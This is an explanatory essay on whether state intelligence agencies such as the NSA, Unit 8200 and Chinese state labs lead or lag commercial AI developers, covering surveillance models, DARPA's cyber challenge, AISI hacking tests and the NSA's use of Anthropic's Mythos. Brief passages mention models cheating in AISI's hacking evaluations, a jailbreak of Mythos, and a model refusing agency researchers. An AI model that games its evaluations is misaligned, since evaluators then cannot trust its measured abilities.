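A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to the features and then produces a vote. The additional training data were phone numbers from NSA reports that mentioned couriers.

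Even the program's best version would flag thousands of innocent people while missing half of the couriers. Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, who worked for Al Jazeera. The analysts were encouraged because the NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, while random selection would have included fewer than one. But the added training data came from the agency's own reports, so the program may have partly learned which phones NSA analysts tended to pick.

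In Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, the data scientist Patrick Ball objects that seven people are too few to train and test a model, and that the results are worthless if the NSA tested the program on records used to train it. The NSA did hold back each courier in turn for testing. By the magazine's account, however, it seems to have used the same ordinary phones for training and testing. If so, the program would have been less likely to flag those phones than new ones, and its real rate of false alarms would be higher than the tests showed.

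The methods were public. Random forests dated from 2001, and the NSA searched all 55 million phones with MapReduce, which Google had published in 2004 as a way to spread work over many computers. According to Softpedia's *NSA experiment tracks over 55 million phones*, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard were partners in the project. The NSA's advantage was having the phone records of much of a country.

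### Osiris and the models behind it

U.S. intelligence agencies were early customers for generative AI that writes text. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) describes a 2019 operation against Chinese fentanyl traffickers in which Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor, used such a program to summarise evidence for possible criminal cases. Although the headline suggests a lead, OpenAI published GPT-2, an early text generator, also in 2019, and the article doesn't show that the agencies had better models than the companies did.

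The CIA's own system, Osiris, also depends on companies. In May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it to summarise unclassified material, with notes on sources, and to ask follow-up questions. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Bajak that it ran on several commercial models, which he would not name. The agency was trying all the major models without committing to one, partly because the best model kept changing. He would not say whether the CIA used generative AI for anything major on classified networks, so this account covers only what the agency was willing to discuss.

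### Unit 8200's Arabic model

Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, went further and trained a large language model, the type of model behind ChatGPT. The Guardian revealed the project in 2025 with two partners, one of which, +972 Magazine, published its account as *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, had already described it in a little-noticed 2024 lecture.

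Before building its own model, the unit tried to get one from OpenAI. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it asked for direct access to the underlying model to run on an internal network, and OpenAI refused. Sayedoff also said that existing models could handle the formal Arabic of newspapers but not the spoken dialects that the unit intercepts. Transcripts of everyday conversation are scarce on the internet, but the unit had millions of them, and even a call asking someone to come outside was useful for training. One source put the total at 100 billion words. The Jerusalem Post reports that the model covers Lebanese dialects as well as Palestinian ones.

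The project made little progress until the war in Gaza began in October 2023, when the army called up reservists who worked on language models at Google, Meta and Microsoft. Employees of the Israeli company AI21 Labs also worked on the project during their reserve duty. One security source said the reservists brought knowledge that only a few companies in the world had. Israel could get that knowledge quickly because it has conscription and a large technology industry, a combination that most states lack.

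The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and +972 Magazine could not establish whether the army had begun to use it. No outsider has tested it. It may well understand Palestinian speech better than any commercial model of its time, since it was built for that purpose with data the companies lacked. It probably did not match the best models in anything else. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 open-weight model, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Even at two tokens per word, 100 billion words would be little more than 1% of that.

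The army also kept using commercial models, and later bought access to OpenAI's model through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, Unit 8200 also stored a vast archive of intercepted calls on Azure.

### What secret data can add to a model

An agency can combine its data with AI in three main ways:

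| Method | How it works | What it suits | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | The developer starts with random parameters and adjusts them using a huge amount of data | Kinds of data that existing models cannot handle | A competitive general model takes trillions of words and an enormous computer |
| Fine-tuning | The developer takes a finished model and trains it further on a smaller set of examples | A dialect, a specialist vocabulary or a repeated task | The developer needs the model's parameters or its maker's help |
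| Document retrieval | Software searches an archive and gives the model the relevant documents along with the question | Facts about particular people, places and events | The model must already be able to understand the documents |

Published accounts do not make clear whether Unit 8200 trained its model from scratch or fine-tuned an existing one. Retrieval alone would not have been enough, because a model that cannot interpret a dialect gains little from retrieved text in that dialect.

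For most other intelligence work, retrieval has a practical advantage over both kinds of training, because the software can check which documents a user has clearance to see and the analyst can look up the source of each claim. A model trained on a secret could reveal it to any user. John Beieler, who led AI work for the Director of National Intelligence, told Bajak that nobody can remove one piece of information from a model and be sure it is gone.

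Intercepted speech is probably the clearest case of a state advantage, because companies cannot legally tap a population's phones. Satellite images are another. Edwards (2026), in *Chris Scolese on AI's Role in NRO's Space-Based Intel Capability Delivery*, reports that the US agency that runs spy satellites had launched more than 200 in two years. But images are hard to learn from until someone has labelled what they show. In 2024 an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets the images, said the US government had modelled and labelled only about 3% of the planet. His agency had asked companies to propose a new type of model for the purpose because existing ones, he said, "don't understand the basics of geography."

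Captured malware gives an agency less of an advantage, since security companies also collect it from their customers' computers. Kaspersky, for example, found the Equation Group's tools. Records of past hacking operations are more exclusive, because a lab can lawfully gather such data only from clients who agree to be attacked. These records can show which intrusions worked against real, defended networks and which ones the defenders noticed. Training on them could make a model much better at avoiding detection, though no public evidence shows that an agency has done this.

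Secret data also tends to include few examples of what an agency is looking for. The NSA had 55 million phones to study but only seven confirmed couriers. A model trained on intercepted conversations, however many, will not learn to write software as well as one trained on the millions of public programs that the labs use.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 as a competition to develop software that finds and fixes flaws without human help. Because the competition was public, it is weak evidence about classified programs, but outsiders can examine its results in unusual detail. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the code of all seven finalists, chosen from 42 teams.

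The organisers planted 63 flaws in 24 real open-source programs. They modelled most of these on old flaws but wrote them afresh, so that the language models could not have seen them in training. The finalists' systems then ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. A system earned up to two points for an input that proved a flaw existed, usually by crashing the program, and up to six for a fix that left the program working. These awards fell by up to half as the deadline approached.

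The table combines all the teams' results, using figures from DARPA (2024) and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws fixed | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real, unplanted flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws in the final, then corrected the number to 63. The teams fixed 68% of all 63 and 80% of those they found, but DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws, not 18.

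DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the agency's figure of $152 per task is the average cost of a success of any kind, including a correct verdict on someone else's bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each planted flaw found. The $6,600 figure is a fairer comparison with what companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, although it overstates the cost of one system because seven teams were searching for the same flaws.

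All seven systems relied on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Two teams fine-tuned open-weight models, but only the winner, Team Atlanta, used its fine-tuned model in the final, and only to find relevant code. Zhang and colleagues explain that fine-tuning was costly, had uncertain results and needed data that was hard to get, so writing good instructions for a leading commercial model was a safer use of a team's time. The rules probably also encouraged this choice, since the three companies donated the model credits.

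The models helped the finalists find more flaws. Zhang and colleagues ran a conventional tool that feeds programs random inputs, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws. The finalists found 22 that it missed. Finding some of these required understanding a file format or a piece of mathematics in the code. But reliability mattered more to the final ranking. Team Atlanta won with 393 points, against 219 for the runner-up, largely because the second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through.

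### Specialized models against general ones

BloombergGPT is the usual example of a specialized model losing to a general one. The financial-data company Bloomberg announced it in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its training data included decades of financial documents, many of them unavailable to rivals. Li, Chan and colleagues compared the two models that year in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, and GPT-4 did better on most of the tasks. GPT-4 was almost certainly trained with far more compute, so the financial documents may have helped BloombergGPT without making up for the difference in scale. A small model trained only to pick out names in financial texts still beat GPT-4 at that task.

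Cybersecurity has followed a similar pattern. In 2025 Cisco adapted a small Llama model for security work and reported that, on some tests, it matched both GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model nearly nine times its size. Specialization saved a great deal of computing, but neither of the comparison models was among the best at the time.

General models have produced the strongest results on simulated attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a mock company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all 10. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, another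 general model, came second with an average of 16. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, scored lower, though AISI gave them fewer full-length attempts and they were tuned for programming rather than hacking.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before.

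These networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the models started with access to them. AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, which may have inflated some scores. The tests therefore don't show that a general model could quietly enter a well-defended network, which is what a signals-intelligence agency needs.

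A specialized model can quickly fall behind general models. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate it grows almost sixfold in a year. If an agency spent a year building a hacking model to beat the current best, general models would have improved that much by the time it finished.

Specializing the software around a model may also matter less than it seems. Zhang and colleagues gave two programs the same Claude model and the same 63 flaws to fix. One program was designed for security work and the other, Claude Code, for general programming. The specialized program fixed 31 flaws for $222, and the general one fixed 33 for $120. Both also produced many fixes that passed the automatic checks but that human reviewers rejected.

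Narrow tools should keep their advantage in jobs where the useful examples are secret, as with a dialect that people rarely write down. They also remain cheaper for simple work at large scale, since running a large language model over the records of 55 million phones would cost far more than running a random forest. But general models can help build these tools. The team that came fourth in DARPA's final had AI write more than 90% of its code.

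### Commercial models with secret data

An agency can use the best model with its own data by putting a commercial model on a classified network and connecting it to the agency's archives, or by fine-tuning the model if the company agrees. Microsoft offered GPT-4 for top-secret networks in May 2024, although the product still needed official approval. In 2026 the NSA adapted Anthropic's Mythos for its own use, and the Pentagon has planned to let companies train models on classified data. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports that the NSA and the military's hacking command set up a joint task force that year to bring in models from OpenAI, Google and others. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" on the market, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*.

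An agency that cannot get a company's cooperation, or does not want the company to know what it is doing, can adapt an open-weight model. AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete doubles every 4.7 months, the agency's fine-tuning would have to increase that length roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times to match the closed models on sale. Good secret data might achieve that for a particular kind of target, but probably not for hacking in general.

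An agency that fine-tunes a model on its secret data must also repeat the work when a better model arrives a few months later. Connecting a searchable archive to the new model takes much less effort.

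## The NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it kept from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A few dozen organizations got early access through Project Glasswing, and the NSA was reportedly one of them. The NSA's use of Mythos provides the most direct public evidence of how a leading signals-intelligence agency compares with the frontier labs, but much of that evidence comes from unnamed officials and some of it is disputed.

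| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws | Official |
| 19 April | First report that the NSA is using Mythos Preview anyway | Unnamed sources |
| Early June | Report that the NSA is using Mythos for offensive operations, with Anthropic engineers at the agency | Press report; extent of the use unclear |
| June | Senator Warner says Mythos broke into almost all classified systems | On the record, but second-hand and disputed |
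| June | Parts of the NSA lose access to Mythos 5 | Unnamed sources |
| Late August | The NSA's deputy director says the agency wants access to all models | Official |
| 27 August | A California court strikes down one of the two labels | Official |
| 10 September | The Pentagon says about 90% of its classified work has moved off Anthropic's models | Official |
| 25 September | An appeals court upholds the other label | Official |
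| 2 December | The NSA urges faster changes to encryption after AI companies report discoveries | Official |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's main family of models, in March 2025. Six months later it insisted that Claude be available for all lawful uses. In a court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it then dropped every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the Pentagon responded with the supply-chain-risk label, which lets it keep a company's products out of its contracts.

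Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two laws behind the label define the risk differently. One concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the California court found that the Pentagon had misused it. The other covers manipulation by "any person", and the appeals court in Washington ruled that this could include Anthropic even if the company meant no harm. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. A month later, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) described the ruling as still in force.

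The case produced some official evidence of dependence on commercial models. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government gave an example of Claude refusing to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and told the court that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an active operation. The military was evidently using a commercial model, or planning to, for work in which a refusal could be fatal.

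To replace Claude, the Pentagon turned to other companies. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said that users of Maven, a military intelligence system, liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better and found xAI's Grok much faster. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying it was a mistake to rely on a single model, because the leading model changes "every month" and "maybe every week". His solution was to use several suppliers. If the government had its own competitive general model suitable for ordinary classified work, this would have been a good time to use it. The government could still have a more secret model, since it would be unlikely to give one to thousands of Maven users.

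### What the NSA did with Mythos

The NSA was using a product from a company that its parent, the Defense Department, had called a risk. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that the White House was discussing the model with Anthropic. Even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security. Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA already had Mythos Preview. The NSA did not respond to questions, and Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment. Reuters, in a story carried by the Indian Express, said it could not immediately verify the report, but later accounts by several outlets support it.

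According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the NSA first ran Mythos on its own systems and then looked for flaws in Microsoft's. In early June, the Financial Times reported that the agency had moved on to offensive work. Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to adapt the model and support its use, according to two summaries of that report, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* and Ferreira's (2026) *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. It is unclear whether the engineers had any part in active operations.

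Accounts differ on how far the offensive work had gone. The Decoder reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations, while TechRepublic reported that it had begun to explore doing so. In August the New York Times, citing current and former officials, called the use experimental. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* relays the Times's description of tests that probed the defenses of US military networks and others that evaluated how well Mythos could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The Times's account is more likely to be right because it is later and more specific. It also fits the June headlines, because finding weak points in a foreign network is offensive work even if nobody has yet broken in.

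### The loss of access in June

In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to approved organizations and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to everyone else. Days later the Trump administration imposed export controls on both. Masnick (2026) writes in *mythos* that a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, prompted the controls, and that Amazon had told the government about it. Anthropic shut off both models on 12 June.

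The order also affected the government's own hackers. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites two people. One said that some NSA analysts had learned on a Friday that they would lose Mythos 5, and the other said that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. But a US official quoted by The Economist's defense editor said that the NSA's red teams, which attack its own networks to test them, no longer had Mythos at all. The administration had lifted the restrictions by late August.

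The interruption suggests that the NSA did not fully control the model. During the court case, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after installation. If the NSA had its own copy of Mythos 5 on a classified network, Anthropic probably could not have switched it off remotely, though lawyers could still have told analysts to stop using it. Either way, American intelligence staff lost a hacking tool because of a decision about foreign customers.

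### Senator Warner's statement

In June, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems ..." The Economist repeated the remark, and it spread quickly online.

The Economist's defense editor then posted a correction from the US official, who said that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was a red-team exercise on internal networks. tportal's *Anthropicov AI otkrio brojne sigurnosne propuste u Nacionalnoj sigurnosnoj agenciji* summarises a similar account from the New York Times. Officials told the newspaper that the NSA had run the tests in a tightly controlled environment, and that Mythos had identified weaknesses but not exploited them.

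Both versions are second-hand. Warner was repeating what Rudd had told him, and the correction came from an unnamed official with an obvious reason to play down a story about insecure classified networks. But the narrower version is easier to believe. "Almost all" classified systems would include many that belong to other agencies and are not connected to each other, and a red team would need permission to attack each of them. Red teams also often start with access that a foreign hacker would first have to gain, so a red team's success within a few hours would not show how quickly an outsider could get in.

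Some people in the industry also thought Mythos was less extraordinary than the early reports implied. They had told Masnick that it was useful but "not magical". By late August, according to Defense One, OpenAI and other developers had introduced models with similar capabilities.

Even the narrow version suggests that the NSA's defenders had no AI model as good as Mythos. If they had, they would presumably have already run it on their networks and dealt with the flaws it found, but the New York Times reports that Mythos found a number of weaknesses. The NSA may have known of them and not fixed them, or its hackers may have had a better tool and kept it from the defenders, but these explanations are less simple.

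### Officials on their need for companies

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, gave the clearest official statement in late August. He said the agency wanted access to all the models on the market. He also said the NSA had used AI in various forms for decades, and that "the transformative change that we see today is what these models can actually do." The remark suggests that the commercial models could do things the agency's earlier AI could not, though an official protecting a secret model would probably say the same in public.

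Defense One notes that "access" could mean that the NSA uses a model through a service the company controls, installs a version on government computers, or only borrows one to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say which models the agency used, or whether any company had let it try an unreleased one. In June, a presidential directive required intelligence and defense agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry, give their staff the most advanced models without delay, and avoid depending on a single company.

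These statements show that senior officials in 2026 regarded companies as the source of the best general models and expected to get models from them. Michael and the directive both proposed reducing the dependence on one company by buying from more of them. The statements do not address whether the government could afford to match the companies' spending.

### The December warning about encryption

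The companies' work also extended to encryption, the NSA's oldest specialty. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA and two other government offices said in a joint statement that AI companies had told the government about new findings that weakened some of the encryption people now rely on, but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that the companies' private warnings came first.

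The NSA did not say which systems were affected or what the companies had found. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, calling such a warning from the agency "quite rare". Two days earlier, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, Anthropic had announced a method that a quantum computer could use even against post-quantum encryption. Specialists who reviewed that threat considered it largely hypothetical for now.

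Companies told the government about the discoveries, but the NSA's mathematicians may already have known about them. If the NSA had found the same weaknesses years earlier, it would have kept quiet while it could exploit them. Once several companies knew, it would have had good reason to issue a warning, because rivals might find or steal the same methods.

The timing of the NSA's guidance is one modest reason to think that the companies were first. The NSA also protects the government's classified networks, and it had been urging a move to quantum-resistant methods since 2015. If it had known of a serious weakness in encryption that those networks used, it could have set an earlier deadline and cited the threat from quantum computers. Instead, it called for immediate action only after the companies came forward. But the weakness may have been too small to worry about until others knew of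 it. It also may not have affected those networks much, since part of the guidance told operators to remove methods that the NSA had never approved for government use.

The arrangement resembles the one over DES in the 1970s, when IBM and the NSA both knew a way to attack the cipher and agreed to keep it secret. In 2026 the companies and the government again knew something that university researchers did not. Outsiders cannot tell who knew first in either case.

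### Does the use of Mythos show that the NSA was behind?

The NSA's willingness to use Mythos despite several drawbacks suggests that the model could do something the agency's own tools could not. The agency needed an exemption from its own department's ban, had to let a vendor's engineers into one of the most secretive organizations in the government, and depended on a product it could lose at short notice. If the NSA had built a model as good as Mythos, it would have gained little by accepting these drawbacks.

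The engineers' presence shows that the NSA lacked inside knowledge of Mythos, which would be true however good the agency's own models were. Anthropic does not publish the model's parameters or training details, so even a very skilled customer would need Anthropic's help to adapt it. Software companies often station staff with large customers for the same reason. There were also only half a dozen engineers, which further weakens the evidence that the NSA was behind.

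An agency that already had a model equal to Mythos might still want a second one, because models trained by different teams tend to miss different flaws. The price would hardly matter to an agency with the NSA's budget. This could explain why the NSA bought access, but it is a less convincing reason for going through a public fight over the vendor.

Testing defenses is a better explanation for the first few months. Foreign states and criminals would eventually have models like Mythos, so the NSA needed to know what such models could do to American networks. It would want to run that test even if it had a better model of its own. But a defensive test does not require the agency to examine networks in China or Iran.

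The NSA may also have had a better model that was too secret for general use. Every extra user raises the risk of a leak, so managers might give most staff a commercial model and reserve their own for a few operations. This would fit the reports that only parts of the agency had Mythos. However, spying on Chinese and Russian networks is among the most sensitive work the NSA does, and the agency would presumably use a secret model there first. According to the New York Times, it was evaluating Mythos for that work.

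The last possibility is that the NSA used Mythos as cover for a more capable model of its own. Rivals who believed the agency relied on a commercial model would underestimate it, and if they noticed a surprising number of attacks, they might attribute them to Anthropic's model. But the public learned of the agency's use of Mythos through leaks, and the NSA would not comment on the first report. Keeping a decoy secret makes little sense unless the leaks were deliberate, and there is no sign that they were. The theory is also hard to test because it is compatible with almost anything the agency could do.

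In the spring of 2026, the NSA probably had no general model as good at hacking as Mythos, at least none available to the teams that received Mythos. A small program hidden from those teams could have had one. The episode provides much less evidence about the agency's narrow tools.

### How the NSA could be ahead with someone else's model

The NSA could still break into some networks better than Anthropic could with the same model or even a newer one. Although Anthropic knows more about the model, the NSA knows more about the targets and may hold stolen network diagrams, intercepted passwords and records of its own past operations. It can also build a copy of a target's network to practise on, and use zero-days from its stockpile when the model can't find a way in.

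Small improvements of this kind compound over a long attack. Suppose that breaking into a ministry takes 20 steps, and that a model with no special knowledge of the network gets each one right 95% of the time. It will complete all 20 in about 36% of attempts (0.95^20). If the NSA's data raise the success rate to 98% per step, the model will succeed in about 67% of attempts. In this invented example, the agency nearly doubles its success rate without improving the underlying model.

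The engineers may also have adapted Mythos to refuse less often, because a commercial model that refuses to attack a real network is of little use to a spy agency, but the published accounts don't cover this. Software around the model could also specify which tools it may use and when to stop, which would reduce the risk of a defender noticing the intrusion.

Getting a model does not automatically change how an agency works. In August, officials were still calling the NSA's use of Mythos experimental. Defense One (2026) reported in September that Imbordino, an NSA official, said analysts would probably use AI "in the near future" to compare scattered pieces of information, which could take days or weeks with current methods. Companies were already selling tools for similar work on ordinary documents.

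Government computer systems can also leave staff with less useful AI tools than a private customer has. An official who used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. The platform did not let the official build agents, which carry out a series of tasks on their own, or connect a model to an email inbox. The NSA's hackers may well have a better setup, but they have to build it on classified networks, where connecting new software is harder.

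## China's state AI work beyond its private companies

The Chinese government has far more power over its AI companies than the US government has over Anthropic, and it also funds much AI research elsewhere. China's best-known models come from private firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Military institutes, state laboratories and defense companies also work on AI. China has kept large technical projects secret before.

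### Who works for the state

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has its own research bodies, including the Academy of Military Science and the National University of Defense Technology, which designed the Tianhe supercomputers. Their best-known language model is ChatBIT, which researchers from the academy and other institutions described in 2024 as a tool for military intelligence work. They built it by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, on about 100,000 military dialogues. Meta's license banned military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban on a model that anyone could download.

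Three civilian laboratories with state backing have trained larger models. In 2021 Pengcheng Laboratory and Huawei published PanGu-α, which had 200 billion parameters and ran on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend chips. The Beijing Academy of AI announced Wu Dao 2.0 the same year. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, but this overstates the difference because Wu Dao was a mixture of experts, which uses only a small share of its parameters for each word. Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes the InternLM family of open-weight models. It built Intern-S1, its 2025 model for scientific work, on Alibaba's Qwen3.

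The PLA spreads its AI contracts widely. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organizations, an average of fewer than two notices each. Money spread this thinly can buy narrow tools and software built around existing models, but not a frontier training run. However, the PLA would hardly announce a contract for a secret program in such notices.

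The police and intelligence services also use contractors. iFlytek, which supplies speech recognition to the police, trains its Spark language models on Huawei chips. I-Soon, whose internal files leaked in 2024, sold hacking services to several security agencies. Little is public about the models hacking contractors use, although Anthropic caught one Chinese state group using Claude in 2025.

### Supercomputers missing from the ranking

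The TOP500 project ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, based on test results that operators choose to submit. China's operators largely stopped submitting their best machines around 2019. Two years later, China had two exascale computers, which can do at least 10^18 calculations a second, before the United States had any.

| Machine | Reported speed on the ranking's test, in exaflop/s | How outsiders learned of it |
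|---|---|---|
| Two systems, 2019 | About 0.26 and 0.315 | Operators withdrew their entries before publication |
| OceanLight, 2021 | 1.05 | Press report in October 2021, then research papers |
| Tianhe-3, 2021 | 1.3 | Press report in October 2021, then a conference talk that gave this speed |
| LineShine, 2026 | 2.198 | Its own entry in the ranking |

The speeds of the first four machines come from Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers*, which relays press reports and a talk by technology analyst David Kahaner. Either 2019 system would have ranked first in the world. TOP500 co-founder Jack Dongarra never received test results for OceanLight or Tianhe-3, and he told SCMP that their performance "remains a mystery" (*No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers*,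 processors run faster when they calculate with fewer digits, so a reported speed means little unless the precision is known.

China hid the machines from the ranking more than from other scientists. OceanLight's existence was public within its first year, and its users won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing, for simulating a quantum circuit. According to The Next Platform, this was the only time the prize had gone to work on an unlisted machine. Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries* reports Dongarra's explanation that China kept quiet because first place might have led the United States to restrict more technology. The machines were also missing from China's own ranking, Data Center Dynamics reported.

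One of the research papers, by Alibaba, Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI and others, described BaGuaLu, a system that trained a model with 14.5 trillion parameters across more than 37 million processor cores on the OceanLight supercomputer. The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* took details of OceanLight's design from this paper. The researchers were measuring how fast the machine could train such a model, not trying to produce a good one. A model that size needs an enormous amount of data and months of training to be of much use.

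BaGuaLu showed that OceanLight could train AI at more than one exaflop/s. At that speed, OceanLight could have done all the calculations needed to train GPT-4 in nearly eight months. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022, so in 2021 the Chinese state owned a computer that could, in theory, have trained a model of that size at about the same time. The state would have had to dedicate the whole machine to that one job, and there is no sign that it did.

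### What the newer machines can train

LineShine is faster, but its rank overstates its AI performance. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that it placed fourth on a test that uses lower-precision arithmetic, as AI training does. It reached 7.92 exaflop/s, against 16.7 for El Capitan, an American government machine. LineShine has no separate AI chips. Tech Wire Asia (2026) cites experts who advise judging its AI performance separately, and notes that most cloud companies don't submit their systems to the ranking. First place is therefore weak evidence of who has the most computing power for AI.

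In *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, Dongarra (2026) dated the start of LineShine's development to 2023 but could not say who made its processors. Kahaner had said in 2021 that the national supercomputing center in Shenzhen, where LineShine is located, planned a two-exaflop/s machine. The design has since changed, and LineShine may be a different project, but outsiders knew the location and approximate speed five years ahead. TOP500 (2026) reported no other big system from China on its November 2026 list.

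*BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tsinghua researchers used another large AI computer to train a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters. The training ran on 12,288 GPUs from a vendor the paper does not name. Each chip has roughly half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022. A national science program helped fund the work.

The paper addresses crashes that occur in training such models when too many words go to the same expert and the chip that holds it runs out of memory. In a test on 512 chips, this happened in about 2.9% of training steps, and restarting took 284 seconds each time. The new software predicts the surge and frees memory in time, for example by moving some intermediate results elsewhere or by discarding them and recalculating them later. Training ran 13% to 14% faster on average than with two rival systems. Like the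 first BaGuaLu paper, this one measures speed and gives no evidence of what a finished model could do.

The next table compares these machines with three well-known training runs. OpenAI published the figure for GPT-3, and the other two are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Training run | Operations | OceanLight, at 1 exaflop/s | The 12,288 GPUs, at 2 exaflop/s | LineShine, at 7.9 exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
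| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 3.5 days | 1.7 days | 11 hours |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 231 days | 115 days | 29 days |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 16 years | 8 years | 2 years |

The figures in LineShine's column are too optimistic, because real training is slower than a benchmark. Even so, the fastest Chinese machine on the public list would need two years for a training run that an American company finished in 2025. The state's known computers were large enough for frontier AI in 2021 but no longer were by 2026. A hidden program would need either a much larger machine than any of these or access to the data centers of China's private companies.

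### The secret chip-making machine

A chipmaking machine is a better example of real secrecy. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to draw circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had finished a working EUV prototype early that year.

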